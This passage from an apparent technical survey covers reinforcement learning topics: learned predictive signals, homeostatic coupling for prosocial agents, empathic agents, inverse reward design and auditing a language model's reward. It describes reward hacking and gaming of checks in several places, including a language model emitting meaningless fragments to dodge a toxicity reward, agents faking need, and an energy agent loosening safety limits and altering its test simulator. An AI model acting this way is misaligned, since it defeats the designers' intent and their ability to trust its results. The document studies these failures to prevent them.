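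Machine receivers, by contrast, did at least as well with the bit cascade. Pilarski and colleagues suggest that the best clock depends on the receiver's abilities. The amount of practice could also explain the difference, since the machines trained for thousands of episodes and the person's sender had five minutes of training.

The participant also used the signals in ways that the designers hadn't planned. He compared the timing of the vibration with his own counting, and when it came too late to act on, he "mainly used it as a checksum". Sometimes he stayed in the sunbeam after a warning to try to collect a reward before the wind arrived. He succeeded 14 times, 13 of them with the tile-coded trace, which gave him more time.

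### How much one bit leaves out

The comparison with the oracle shows that a learned prediction can be nearly as useful as perfect knowledge when both are compressed in the same way. Because the oracle also sent only one bit, the comparison doesn't show how much information the one-bit token loses. In a preliminary test, Pilarski and colleagues let the sender choose among more than two messages. Receivers tended to learn more slowly but eventually earned more, so one bit does seem to leave out useful information.

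The one-bit signal leaves out how soon the gust will come. The designers set the threshold for a receiver three steps from shelter, so the warning would be too early for a receiver one step away and too late for a slower one. If the sender passed on the countdown, each receiver could apply its own threshold. A receiver with a memory can recover some of this timing from a single bit, as the participant did by learning how long after the vibration the wind usually came.

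The cumulant, policy, termination rule and threshold precisely define the token's meaning for the sender. An engineer can check the token against a record of the wind. The token's meaning for the receiver is harder to check because it exists only in the receiver's behaviour and can differ from the sender's meaning, as with the bias unit.

The receiver's actions don't affect the wind, so the sender's predictions can't become stale in the way Zhao and Li describe for teams. Warnings about events that the receiver can prevent would be less stable. Suppose one courier warns another about collisions at a blind corner. If the warnings work, collisions stop, the first courier learns to predict none, and the warnings stop too. The first courier would do better to predict what would happen if the second ignored the warning, but it could learn this only from occasions when a courier ignored one.

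### Choosing what to predict

People chose the signals, timescales and thresholds in the Frost Hollow experiments. An agent choosing its own predictions would have infinitely many options. It could try random ones and replace those that don't help, but most would be useless.

Kearney, Günther and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Useful Predictions by Meta-gradient Descent to Improve Decision-making*, let the agent adjust its predictions gradually instead:

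1. The agent uses its current predictions as inputs when it chooses an action.
2. It compares the result with the value it expected, which gives an error.
3. It calculates how a small change in each prediction's cumulant or policy would have affected the square of that error.
4. It changes the cumulants and policies in the direction that reduces the error, while it continues to learn the predictions themselves.

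They tested this in Monsoon World, where a farmer decides at each step whether to water a field. Watering earns a reward of 1 in a drought, and not watering earns 1 in a monsoon. The farmer can't see the season, only the result of the last action. An agent with no predictions did no better than chance. A second agent used two predictions chosen by experts, which were estimates of how long it would be until watering would work and until it would fail, and it did almost perfectly. A third agent chose its own two predictions and did about as well as the second.

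This is a promising result in a very small world, with two actions and four hidden states. The designers still fixed the number of predictions and their timescale, and the method was sensitive to the learning rates. The method is also designed to reduce errors rather than to increase reward. In Monsoon World, smaller errors came with higher reward, but an agent could also have small errors because it reliably earns very little.

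Other projects use a separate "question network" to propose cumulants. In *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (2019), learning to predict the proposed signals helps train the agent's main network, but the agent doesn't use the predictions directly to choose actions. *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels* (2023) first divides an image into parts meant to correspond to objects, then proposes a cumulant for each part and gives the resulting predictions to the agent as inputs. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) applies the idea to a stock-trading agent.

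These methods use the main task's reward to choose which predictions to learn, so they have the same limitation as features learned from rewards. For example, a courier agent rewarded only for delivering parcels has no reason to predict broken vases.

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) considers the related question of where an agent's objectives could come from if no external task supplies them. He proposes a higher-order objective defined by features of the agent itself. He doesn't apply this to general value functions, but such an objective could in principle select predictions without using a task's reward. The owner would then have to check whether the courier's predictions included any about vases.

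## Agents that share internal bodily states

The token in the Frost Hollow warned of a wind that already mattered to the receiver because it would take the receiver's heat. A signal about the sender's own condition may not matter to the receiver. If one courier robot signals that its battery is nearly flat, another can understand the signal and still have no reason to help. Some researchers have tried to supply a reason by making one agent's internal state affect another's reward. They start from homeostasis, the process by which living things keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within safe limits.

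### Reward as the reduction of a need

In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward comes from changes inside the agent's own body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define rewards as outcomes that fulfil physiological needs. The agent has a set point, which is its ideal internal state, and a drive D, which measures how far it currently is from that point. Its reward at each step is the reduction in drive:

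r = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

where β sets the scale. The same food is therefore worth more to a hungrier agent. Suppose the set point for energy is 0, the drive is the square of the agent's energy, β is 100, and a piece of food adds 0.1:

| Energy before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 9 |
| −0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | −1 |

Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking this kind of reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, note that the proof requires discounting. To see why, suppose β is 1 and the drive falls from 4 to 0 in two steps, through either 1 or 3. Without discounting, both paths earn 4 because the intermediate drive cancels out. With γ at 0.9, the path through 1 earns 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 and the path through 3 earns 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7,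 so the agent prefers to get close to its set point sooner.

The agent may also accept a small deviation now to avoid a larger one later. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, a bell signalled that cold was coming, and the animal learned to start shivering when it rang.

A single drive can cover several needs. If the drive is the straight-line distance from the set point, an agent that is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water has a drive of 5. Eating one unit of food lowers it by 0.53, compared with 1 if the agent were not thirsty. Yoshida and colleagues report that needs compete in a similar way in animals. The reward is still a single number, and a robot's designer still has to choose the set points and the shape of the drive.

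### Sharing food through a mesh

Capuchin monkeys sometimes share food through a mesh with a neighbour that has none. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) models a minimal version of this situation with two agents. One agent, the possessor, has food and chooses at each step whether to eat it or pass it. The other, the partner, can only receive it. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step, and only food restores it. An episode ends when either agent has been low for ten steps in a row.

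They compared four versions of the possessor:

- With no connection, it senses only its own energy and receives reward only for reducing its own drive.
- With observation, it also senses the partner's energy, but its reward is the same.
- With coupling, it can't sense the partner's energy, but its drive becomes D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner.
- With both, it senses the partner's energy and has the coupled drive.

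Only the two versions with coupling learned to keep both agents fed. With coupling alone, the possessor passed food very often, presumably because it couldn't tell when the partner needed any. When it could also perceive the partner's state, it passed food more selectively, when the partner needed it.

In the second task, the partner sits at the left end of a row of five positions and the food is at the right end, so the possessor has to fetch food, carry it across and pass it to the partner. Energy is continuous, with the same set point, drive, scale and food value as in the table above. Each agent loses 0.003 per step. The episode ends if either agent's energy goes below −1 or above 1, so overfeeding can also end it.

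In the third task, both agents move around a two-dimensional field and can feed each other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move. Random accidents also immobilise agents, with a probability of 0.0005 per step. An agent immobilised at −0.7 loses 0.001 per step, so its partner has about 300 steps to bring food. The coupled agents learned to do this. In both larger tasks, agents with no connection or with observation alone did not learn to help.

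### Reading a partner's expression

So far, the simulator had given the possessor the partner's exact energy, either as an observation or through its reward. Yoshida and Man then replaced this with something closer to a facial expression. A fixed neural network with random weights, identical for both agents, turns each agent's energy into five numbers that the other agent can see.

The possessor learns from its own body how to read these expressions. It always knows its own energy and expression, so it can train a second network, the decoder, to estimate energy from expression. It then applies the decoder to the partner's expression and squares the result to estimate the partner's drive, without needing to know the partner's true energy.

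Yoshida and Man tested this in the row of five positions, with 20 runs per condition. They also ran each condition with a decoder that kept its random initial weights. The possessor could observe either the partner's raw expression or the decoded energy. The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
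|---|---|---|
| Observes raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Observes decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling, observes raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupling, observes decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that starts at its set point and never eats would last about 333 steps, so the possessors that only observed helped little, if at all. Coupling made a large difference. Adding observation seems to have helped further, but the intervals for 2,147 and 2,812 overlap.

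The right-hand column is puzzling because coupling to a meaningless reading of the partner's expression still extended survival several times over. Yoshida and Man don't explain this, but they suspect that continuous energy levels play a part, since untrained decoders gave no such benefit in the first task. The explanation may be that the set point is 0. The output of a small random network often moves further from 0 as its input does, so the square of the output could roughly track the partner's drive without any training. This would work for only some random networks, which would fit the very wide intervals.

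### How much the coupling assumes

Yoshida and Man conclude that agents motivated by self-regulation need an additional coupling mechanism before they will help each other. But the coupled drive changes the reward to

r = β × (reduction in own drive) + 0.5β × (reduction in partner's drive)

so the designer has in effect paid the possessor to help. Suppose the possessor's energy is −0.1, the partner's is −0.5, and there is one piece of food. Eating it earns the possessor 1, and passing it earns 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. Without coupling, passing earns nothing. An earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), is more explicit about this and describes the coupling as a hypothetical term in the reward function.

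The set-up also explains why observation fails. In the first two tasks, the partner can do nothing for the possessor, so a possessor that cares only about its own energy should ignore the partner's energy. The partner's death ends the episode, but a well-fed possessor loses nothing when this happens, because it has no drive left to reduce.

In the third task, a selfish agent has almost no reason to help its partner, even though it might later need help itself, so the test is less fair than it looks. Each agent has an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and with γ at 0.99, a benefit 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value. The experiments do show that agents can learn the behaviour that the coupled reward favours, including fetching and carrying food, and that they can do so with an estimate of the partner's need learned from their own bodies.

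Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the comparison with a hand-written controller that plans ahead and doesn't learn. In a one-step version, the possessor started with 0.55 units of energy and the partner with 0.20. The possessor ate the food if the coupling strength was below about 0.91 and passed it otherwise. In a corridor version, the coupled possessor carried food to the partner and passed it at step 9. Switching off the coupling, or basing it on the wrong partner's energy, ended the helping. At higher metabolic rates, none of the coupling strengths Sanyal tried led to a rescue.

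Sanyal recognises that without coupling, the partner's state cannot affect the controller's score, so observation was bound to fail. Sanyal also argues that the coupling is more than a relabelled bonus for helping, because the partner's distress enters the possessor's internal state and the planner scores only that state. This distinction seems slight, because one of the four terms in the score is the coupled distress, which is the possessor's own distress plus a multiple of the partner's.

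The objective also remains scalar. An agent that kept the two drives separate could adjust to a new coupling strength without relearning what each action does to each body, as with the vector rewards. *Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence via Differentiable Internal Alignment Embeddings* (Rathva, Srivastava and Mishra, 2025) proposes giving each agent an internal vector that tracks predicted harm and spreads between neighbouring agents. The agent still compares actions by the vector's length, which is one number, and designers have to define harm. The proposal is purely theoretical so far.

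### Imagining another agent's position

An agent can also estimate how another is doing without reading its expression. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), a robot first learns ordinary action values from its own rewards. After each step, it constructs the state in which it and the other agent have switched positions, and estimates how valuable that state would be to itself. A second network learns a weighted average of the robot's own value and this estimate, and the robot acts on that average. The weight on its own value is its "selfishness".

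In the first test, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. When they collide, the one above or to the right harms the other. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it survives, regardless of the cat's welfare. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often because they had learned from their own injuries how harmful a collision is. They also survived less well, because harming the cat removes the only danger in the room.

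In the second test, a robot and a randomly moving human collect nine batteries. The first battery is worth 1 to whoever takes it, and each one after that is worth 0.1 less. Equal weights on the two values led to the most equal division. At a selfishness of 0.25, the robot took less than the human.

Bussmann and colleagues hand-wrote the code for swapping places, and it needs information about the cat's surroundings even when the robot can't see the cat. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) works towards removing some of this help by having an agent infer which part of its environment is another agent and what that agent is trying to do.

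A deeper problem is that the imagined value describes what the robot could achieve in the cat's place, with the robot's skills and tastes. A robot may value wall sockets, which don't matter to a cat. Bussmann and colleagues suggest recording more than a scalar reward, such as whether the reward reflects physical harm or only the robot's task. The robot could then assume that others dislike falling without assuming that they want to charge their batteries.

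Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, try to avoid assuming that others share the agent's task. Their agent generates many random reward functions and learns from its own experience how well it could do under each. A state that leaves few options scores badly under almost all of them. The agent then applies these value estimates to the other's state and receives a bonus for actions that raise the other's values more than doing nothing would. It also receives a penalty for actions that lower its own values under the random rewards, which discourages irreversible damage.

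The test is based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step, with no reward for rescues or for leaving vats intact. It can learn what being stuck is like because it gets stuck if it walks into a vat. In a layout where a rescue required a detour, an agent with only the task reward never saved the person, while the full method saved them 99.8% of the time. In another layout, with nobody in danger, the full method left 99.2% of vats intact, compared with 3.8% for the task reward alone. Empathic Deep Q-Learning rescued people mainly when their vat was close to its route.

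The random rewards make the estimate less dependent on the agent's task, but they introduce the assumption that having more options is better. This works for a drowning child, but an agent using the same method might also smash a vat in which somebody was happily hiding.

### Concern that a partner can exploit

The other agents in these tests were passive, random or unable to move. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) studied partners that can take advantage of an agent's concern for them. Active inference is a theory in which an agent chooses actions based on both how well the expected outcomes match its preferences and how much it expects to learn. Their agent predicts what its partner will do and scores each action by a weighted average of the two agents' expected payoffs, with a fixed weight λ on the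 partner's payoff.

Pairs of agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Among pairs that learned to predict each other, those with λ at 0 never cooperated with each other, while those with λ at 0.6 did so in 95% of rounds.

When an agent with λ at 0.6 met a selfish one, it kept cooperating and earned 4.99 less per round. Against a partner that always defected, it predicted the defections almost perfectly and still cooperated, because cooperating with a defector scores 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3, while defecting scores 1. With any λ above 0.2, cooperating with a known defector scores higher than defecting. The exploitation follows from the objective, as the helping did in the food-sharing tasks, so better prediction can't prevent it.

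Prediction matters more when the partner reciprocates. Against a partner that copied the agent's previous move, an agent with λ = 0.3 cooperated in 47% of rounds when it considered only the current round and in about 95% when it looked two rounds ahead. Observing or predicting a partner can therefore support cooperation when cooperating benefits the agent, but the partner behind the mesh had no way to provide that benefit.

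Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ depend on how much the partner seems to care in return, but they haven't implemented it. This would protect the agent from defectors, but it could also make the agent stop helping a partner that can't show concern, such as one that is trapped or immobilised. The agent would therefore need to tell whether a partner is unable or unwilling to reciprocate.

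### Partners that differ or mislead

Yoshida and Man's decoder works because both agents turn energy into expressions in the same way. Suppose one model of courier robot flashes its light faster as its battery runs down, while another flashes faster as it charges. A decoder trained on the first model would decode the second model's full battery as empty. The possessor would then bring charge to robots that didn't need it and neglect those that did. The decoder's error on the possessor's own body would remain low, so an engineer would have to check the decoder against the partner's actual battery to detect the problem.

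*EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2023) deals with agents that want different things. Suppose one agent collects green pellets and the other red. A network learns to alter the second agent's view of the world, changing as little as possible, so that the first agent would choose the action the second actually took. In this case, it should learn to swap the colours. The first agent can then use its own values to estimate how much the second wants a red pellet. A person can inspect the altered view to see what the network has treated as equivalent.

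Senadeera and colleagues tested the method in four games, two in which the learning agent could open a door for another agent and two in which it could harm that agent. In the last two, the learning agent did less harm than both a selfish agent and one using an earlier method for inferring the other's rewards. The method needs a record of what the other agent saw and did, and the two agents must be similar enough for a translation to exist. It also learns from choices, so it would learn little if the other agent could only sit and wait for food.

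None of these experiments tests deliberate misreporting. In Yoshida and Man's tasks, an agent's expression is a fixed function of its energy, so it can't lie. If the partner could choose its expression, it would have a reason to exaggerate its need for food. Suppose both agents have an energy of −0.1. The agent holding the food earns a reward of 1 for eating it and 0.5 for passing it, so it eats. If the partner's expression decodes as −0.5, passing appears to earn 4.5, and the partner gets the food. The partner's set point limits this deception because eating once it was full would harm it, but a robot whose goal was to hoard charge would have no such limit.

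The possessor could also cheat, as when a courier whose reward depends on how another courier's light looks covers that light to raise the reward. Yoshida and Man's agents have no action that would let them do this, but a physical robot might. A reward calculated from the battery's measured charge would be harder to manipulate, but it would require access to the partner's internal state, which the decoder was meant to make unnecessary.

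## Inverse reward design

A courier that covers another robot's light raises its own reward without helping anyone. Researchers call this reward hacking. The agent increases the proxy reward, the one its designer wrote down, while making things worse by the designer's standards. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that circled to collect points and never won the race. A proxy can also fail because of an omission, as when a designer who never thought about vases leaves them out of the reward.

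Writing a proxy reward that no agent can exploit is nearly impossible. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. One exception is a proxy that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, but few designers can write one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. This evidence is good only for the situations the designer had in mind. If those situations contained no vases, the reward written for vases is very weak evidence of how the designer wants the robot to treat them.

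### From one reward to many

The method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features with unknown weights w. The designer writes proxy weights ŵ and expects the robot to use them in a known training environment. Let Φ(ŵ) be the expected total of each feature when the robot does so, the same kind of prediction as successor features. The designer's true opinion of that behaviour is then w · Φ(ŵ), and the method assumes that designers tend to write proxies for which this is high:

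P(ŵ | w) = exp(β w · Φ(ŵ)) / Z(w)

The number β describes how good the designer is at this. If β is 0, every proxy is equally likely, and if it is very large, the designer almost always writes one that produces the best available behaviour. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w | ŵ) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · Φ(ŵ)) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the proxy.

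The normalising constant Z(w) sums exp(β w · Φ) over every proxy the designer could have written. Without it, the robot would favour weights that give all behaviour high reward. It is hard to compute because each proxy requires solving a separate planning problem, and there may be infinitely many proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first samples a limited number of proxies and plans for each. The second sums over possible trajectories instead of proxies, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward from demonstrations. The robot works out how the proxy would make it behave in training and treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times.

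### A map without lava

Suppose a designer tests a robot on a map with two routes to a target, one with four steps of dirt and the other with two steps of grass. The true weight of a step is −1 on dirt, −1 or −3 on grass, and −10, −1 or 8 on lava. This gives six possible rewards, all equally likely at first. The designer hasn't thought about lava and writes −1 for dirt, −3 for grass and −1 for lava.

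With this proxy, the robot takes the dirt route, which scores −4 against −6 for the grass. It would do the same with any of the three proxies that set grass at −3, and would take the grass with the other three. If β is 1, the likelihood of the written proxy is

- e⁻⁴ / (3e⁻⁴ + 3e⁻⁶) = 0.29 if the true weight of grass is −3
- e⁻⁴ / (3e⁻⁴ + 3e⁻²) = 0.04 if it is −1

The six rewards started out equally likely and these six likelihoods happen to add up to 1, so they are also the posterior probabilities:

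| | Lava −10 | Lava −1 | Lava 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −3 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Grass −1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The robot is now 88% sure that grass has a weight of −3, but it has learned nothing about lava, because writing −10 or 8 for lava would have produced the same behaviour on this map.

### Planning for the worst weight

Now the robot faces a new map. The direct route has two steps of dirt and one of lava, and a detour has five steps of dirt. Once the robot has predicted these counts, it can score both routes under every weight without any further planning:

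| Weight of lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −12 | −5 |
| −1 | −3 | −5 |
| 8 | 6 | −5 |
| Average score | −3 | −5 |
| Worst score | −12 | −5 |

A robot that followed the proxy reward literally would walk into the lava, and so would one that maximised the average score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot maximise the worst-case score, so it takes the detour around the lava.

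This rule depends on which option counts as zero. If the robot scored routes relative to the direct route, that route would always score 0, while the detour would score 7, −2 or −11. Because the detour's worst score is below 0, the robot would take the direct route through the lava. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by scoring relative to the average feature counts from training. Those counts include no lava, so only plans that enter lava have an uncertain score.

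They also found that choosing the worst weights separately at each step was safer than choosing them once for the whole route. The robot works with a limited sample of weight vectors, and a single vector may not assign a pessimistic reward to every kind of terrain at once.

### The Lavaland experiments

Lavaland is a simulated grid in which the robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot entered lava, compared with a robot that treated the proxy as the true reward.

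In the two simplest versions, the robot had features that identified the terrain, and the experimenters drew the proxy weights at random. One version tested side effects by adding lava to the test map. The other tested reward hacking with two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. The robot could not tell from training which sensor the designer had relied on, so it headed for a target that both sensors recognised. Inverse reward design reduced visits to lava in both versions.

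The harder versions had no lava feature. The robot saw each cell as 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot about lava. In one version, the experimenters fitted a linear reward to 1,000 sample observations of the three safe terrains. The robot still avoided lava nearly as well as in the simple versions, because many weightings of the 50 numbers fit the safe terrains equally well, and some of them penalise lava.

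In the other version, a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy used the labels. All the methods did much worse. The classifier had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell as a target, which removed the information the robot needed.

These results show that the method beats taking the proxy reward literally, which is a weak baseline. Everything unfamiliar in Lavaland is harmful, so a robot that avoided unfamiliar cells might have done just as well. Inverse reward design should have an advantage when a feature is familiar but never affected the robot's choices in training, but Lavaland doesn't test that case separately.

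### Combining rewards from several environments

When a designer tries to write one reward for every environment, fixing the robot's behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. The robot multiplies the likelihoods of these rewards to find weights for a single reward that could explain all of them.

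For example, suppose the courier's owner prefers two parcels and no broken vases to three parcels and two broken vases in one building, which implies a penalty of more than 0.5 per vase. In a second building, the owner prefers four parcels and one broken vase to one parcel and none, which implies a penalty below 3. The owner might write a penalty of 8 for the first building and 0.1 for the second. Each penalty gives the preferred result only in the building it was written for, and their average of 4.05 fails in the second. However, the two penalties are consistent as evidence about what the owner wants, and together they place the penalty between 0.5 and 3.

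Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people designing rewards for grid worlds and 60 designing them for a robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Participants set the reward weights with sliders, either for one environment at a time or for all of them together. Designing for one environment at a time took 51.4% less time on average. It also led to 69.8% less regret (the true reward lost compared with the best possible plan) in new environments. Regret was still lower than with joint design when the experimenters applied the same Bayesian inference to the jointly designed reward, so the inference alone doesn't explain the improvement.

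The experimenters showed participants the path they wanted the robot to take, which made the task easier than real reward design. In follow-up studies, the method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features, and made little difference when it contained two or all five. Ratner and colleagues also plan with the average of the posterior, so their robot would have walked into the lava in the example above.

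### Asking the designer

A finished proxy reward mainly shows which behaviour the designer considers best in training, and gives little information about how the designer would rank the alternatives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a program that buys flights for a user, Alice. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight leg. After she penalises price and stops, the program picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, so she stops adjusting the reward. She never discovers that she forgot to penalise overnight legs, and the program later buys her an overnight flight.

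The method would ask Alice to choose between two rewards that ignore stops. The first would lead to a $6 overnight flight and the second to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but choosing the second shows that she would pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight.

The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain. This is its uncertainty about Alice's answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain given her true reward. The subtraction rules out questions whose answers are unpredictable only because Alice would find them hard. She answers either by choosing from a short list of rewards or by setting the weights of one or a few features while the program fixes the rest.

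In simulations, asking as few as five questions, even with randomly chosen short lists, led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing the questions by information gain improved behaviour further. By asking only about simpler rewards, in the form of weighted sums, the method could also infer a reward with hundreds of terms for interactions between features.

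A program also simulated the designer's answers, so these tests don't show how well people would answer the questions. If the training map has no lava, no question about that map can reveal lava's weight in the reward function. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines answers from a batch of environments and penalises plans whose reward varies widely across the reward weights that remain possible. The larger batch helps with lava only if at least one of its maps contains lava.

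### Features, errors and caution

One objection is that the robot can consider only the candidate rewards its designers gave it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if the features were the red, green and blue values of each terrain's colour, probably no weighted sum of them would come close to the true reward. The objection applies less to the version with 50 raw observations, since the robot was cautious about lava without a feature for it. But the observations still have to differ in a way that some candidate reward penalises.

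A wrong set of candidate reward functions can also make the robot overconfident. When Mindermann and colleagues assumed that a non-linear reward was linear, the method inferred a reward with fairly little uncertainty, but that reward led to bad behavior in new environments. This is worse than being uncertain about the weight of lava, because a confident robot has no reason to be careful or to ask.

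The model of the designer is also simple, treating mistakes as random and independent. But a designer who undervalues vases in one building will probably do so in the next, and Ratner and colleagues' method would count the second mistake as independent evidence for the first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose modeling systematic errors and testing those models on people. Increasingly, the designer may not be a person. *RDA* (2026) defines reward design as a task for a system that receives an instruction, such as text or a video, and writes the reward. Interpreting such a reward would require a model of both the system's errors and the gaps in the instruction.

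Planning for the worst also makes a robot avoid good surprises. In the example, the robot took the detour even though lava had a one-in-three chance of being worth 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold, and suggest asking the designer. If the robot in the example learned the weight of lava before choosing, it would score −5, −3 or 6, for an average of −0.67, compared with −5 for always taking the detour. Asking would be worthwhile if it lowered the score by less than 4.33 points.

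The posterior transfers better than a stored value function because it describes what the designer wants rather than what one robot can do. A second robot with a different body could use it if it had the same features and predicted its own feature counts.

### Auditing a language model's objective

Similar mathematics can help to investigate a trained agent. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a range of rewards that could explain how training changed a language model. This is inverse reinforcement learning rather than inverse reward design, because they start from behaviour, but in both methods several rewards can fit the same evidence.

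They first trained language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then gave the original and trained versions the same prompts and compared the completions. A fixed network turned each completion into a list of features, and the method looked for weights w under which the trained version's completions scored higher:

P(trained version's completion is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α w · Δφ))

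Here Δφ is the difference between the two completions' features, and α is a fixed scale. The method processed the data in five rounds, each starting from the range of weights remaining after the previous round.

For a model with about a billion parameters, five rounds left a far smaller range of plausible weights than a single-round version of the method. The log-determinant, which measures the size of the range, fell from −196 to −897. But the share of pairs that the inferred reward ranked correctly fell slightly, from 76.0% to 75.2%. The range can narrow around the wrong weights, so the narrowing alone is weak evidence that the method found the true objective.

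Bou and colleagues also retrained the original model with the inferred rewards, which is a better test. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which the model avoided toxic words by producing harmless but meaningless fragments such as "Edit. And". Training with rewards from later rounds produced coherent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training with the real classifier did.

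The remaining uncertainty was also useful. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward distinguished the affected outputs with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier scored only 0.55 to 0.58. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and an output's distance from the training data, but this is less impressive because the variance of a weighted sum grows with distance almost by definition.

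The largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters, and most completions were about 20 tokens long. They also knew the true reward, which an auditor of a commercial model might not. *IR³* (2026), which aims to detect and reduce reward hacking, similarly compares the rewards it reconstructs from a tuned language model with five known reward models. An auditing method must work on known rewards, but that doesn't guarantee it will work on an objective that nobody wrote down.

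### How much information a safe proxy needs

All these methods try to extract more from what the designer has supplied. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much the designer would have to supply for a very capable agent to be safe. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, and compare two uninformed agents. One is a robot controlled by an untrained network, which falls over and does little harm. The other is a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward and might rearrange the world to do so. They define a catastrophe as an outcome worse than a threshold set between the results of these two agents.

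Their main theorem gives the least information, in bits, that a proxy must contain about the true reward for the agent to stay above the threshold on average:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [ t log₂(t/ε) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − ε)) ]

- t is the safety threshold, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1.
- ε is slightly above the value of the result when a capable agent maximises an arbitrary reward.
- p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome.

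The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. The proxy has to identify a safe outcome, another in case the first isn't possible, and so on.

Whether the bound is prohibitive depends on the numbers. If t is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. But for an agent that maintains an energy company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

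They also assume that the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. Real preferences are more connected than this, and the courier needs only two weights to work out how its owner values every combination of parcels and vases. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups, and they argue that the requirement would remain enormous. This theorem still excludes the weighted sums used in inverse reward design, which connect the values of all outcomes. The theorems are therefore most worrying for outcomes that the designer's features fail to describe. In the energy example, a reward for fewer outages could lead the agent to loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, and then to alter the simulator that tests its code.

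Marklund and colleagues also prove that a weak proxy can be useful to a limited agent. Under a mild condition, some proxy and some degree of optimisation will do better than an uninformed policy, however little information the designer can supply. In practice, developers can limit optimisation by stopping training early or by keeping the agent close to its original behaviour. The theorem doesn't establish how much to optimise, and a limited agent achieves less.

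Inferring a range of rewards isn't enough to avoid the main theorem, because a robot that scores each outcome by its average or worst weight is still maximising a fixed proxy. But the theorem assumes the designer supplies everything before the agent learns about its surroundings. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent update its proxy as it works, by asking about outcomes it is unsure of or by learning from the designer's reactions. A robot standing in front of lava needs to know about only one terrain, and the designer can answer with a number or explain the danger in words.

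## Learning from written feedback

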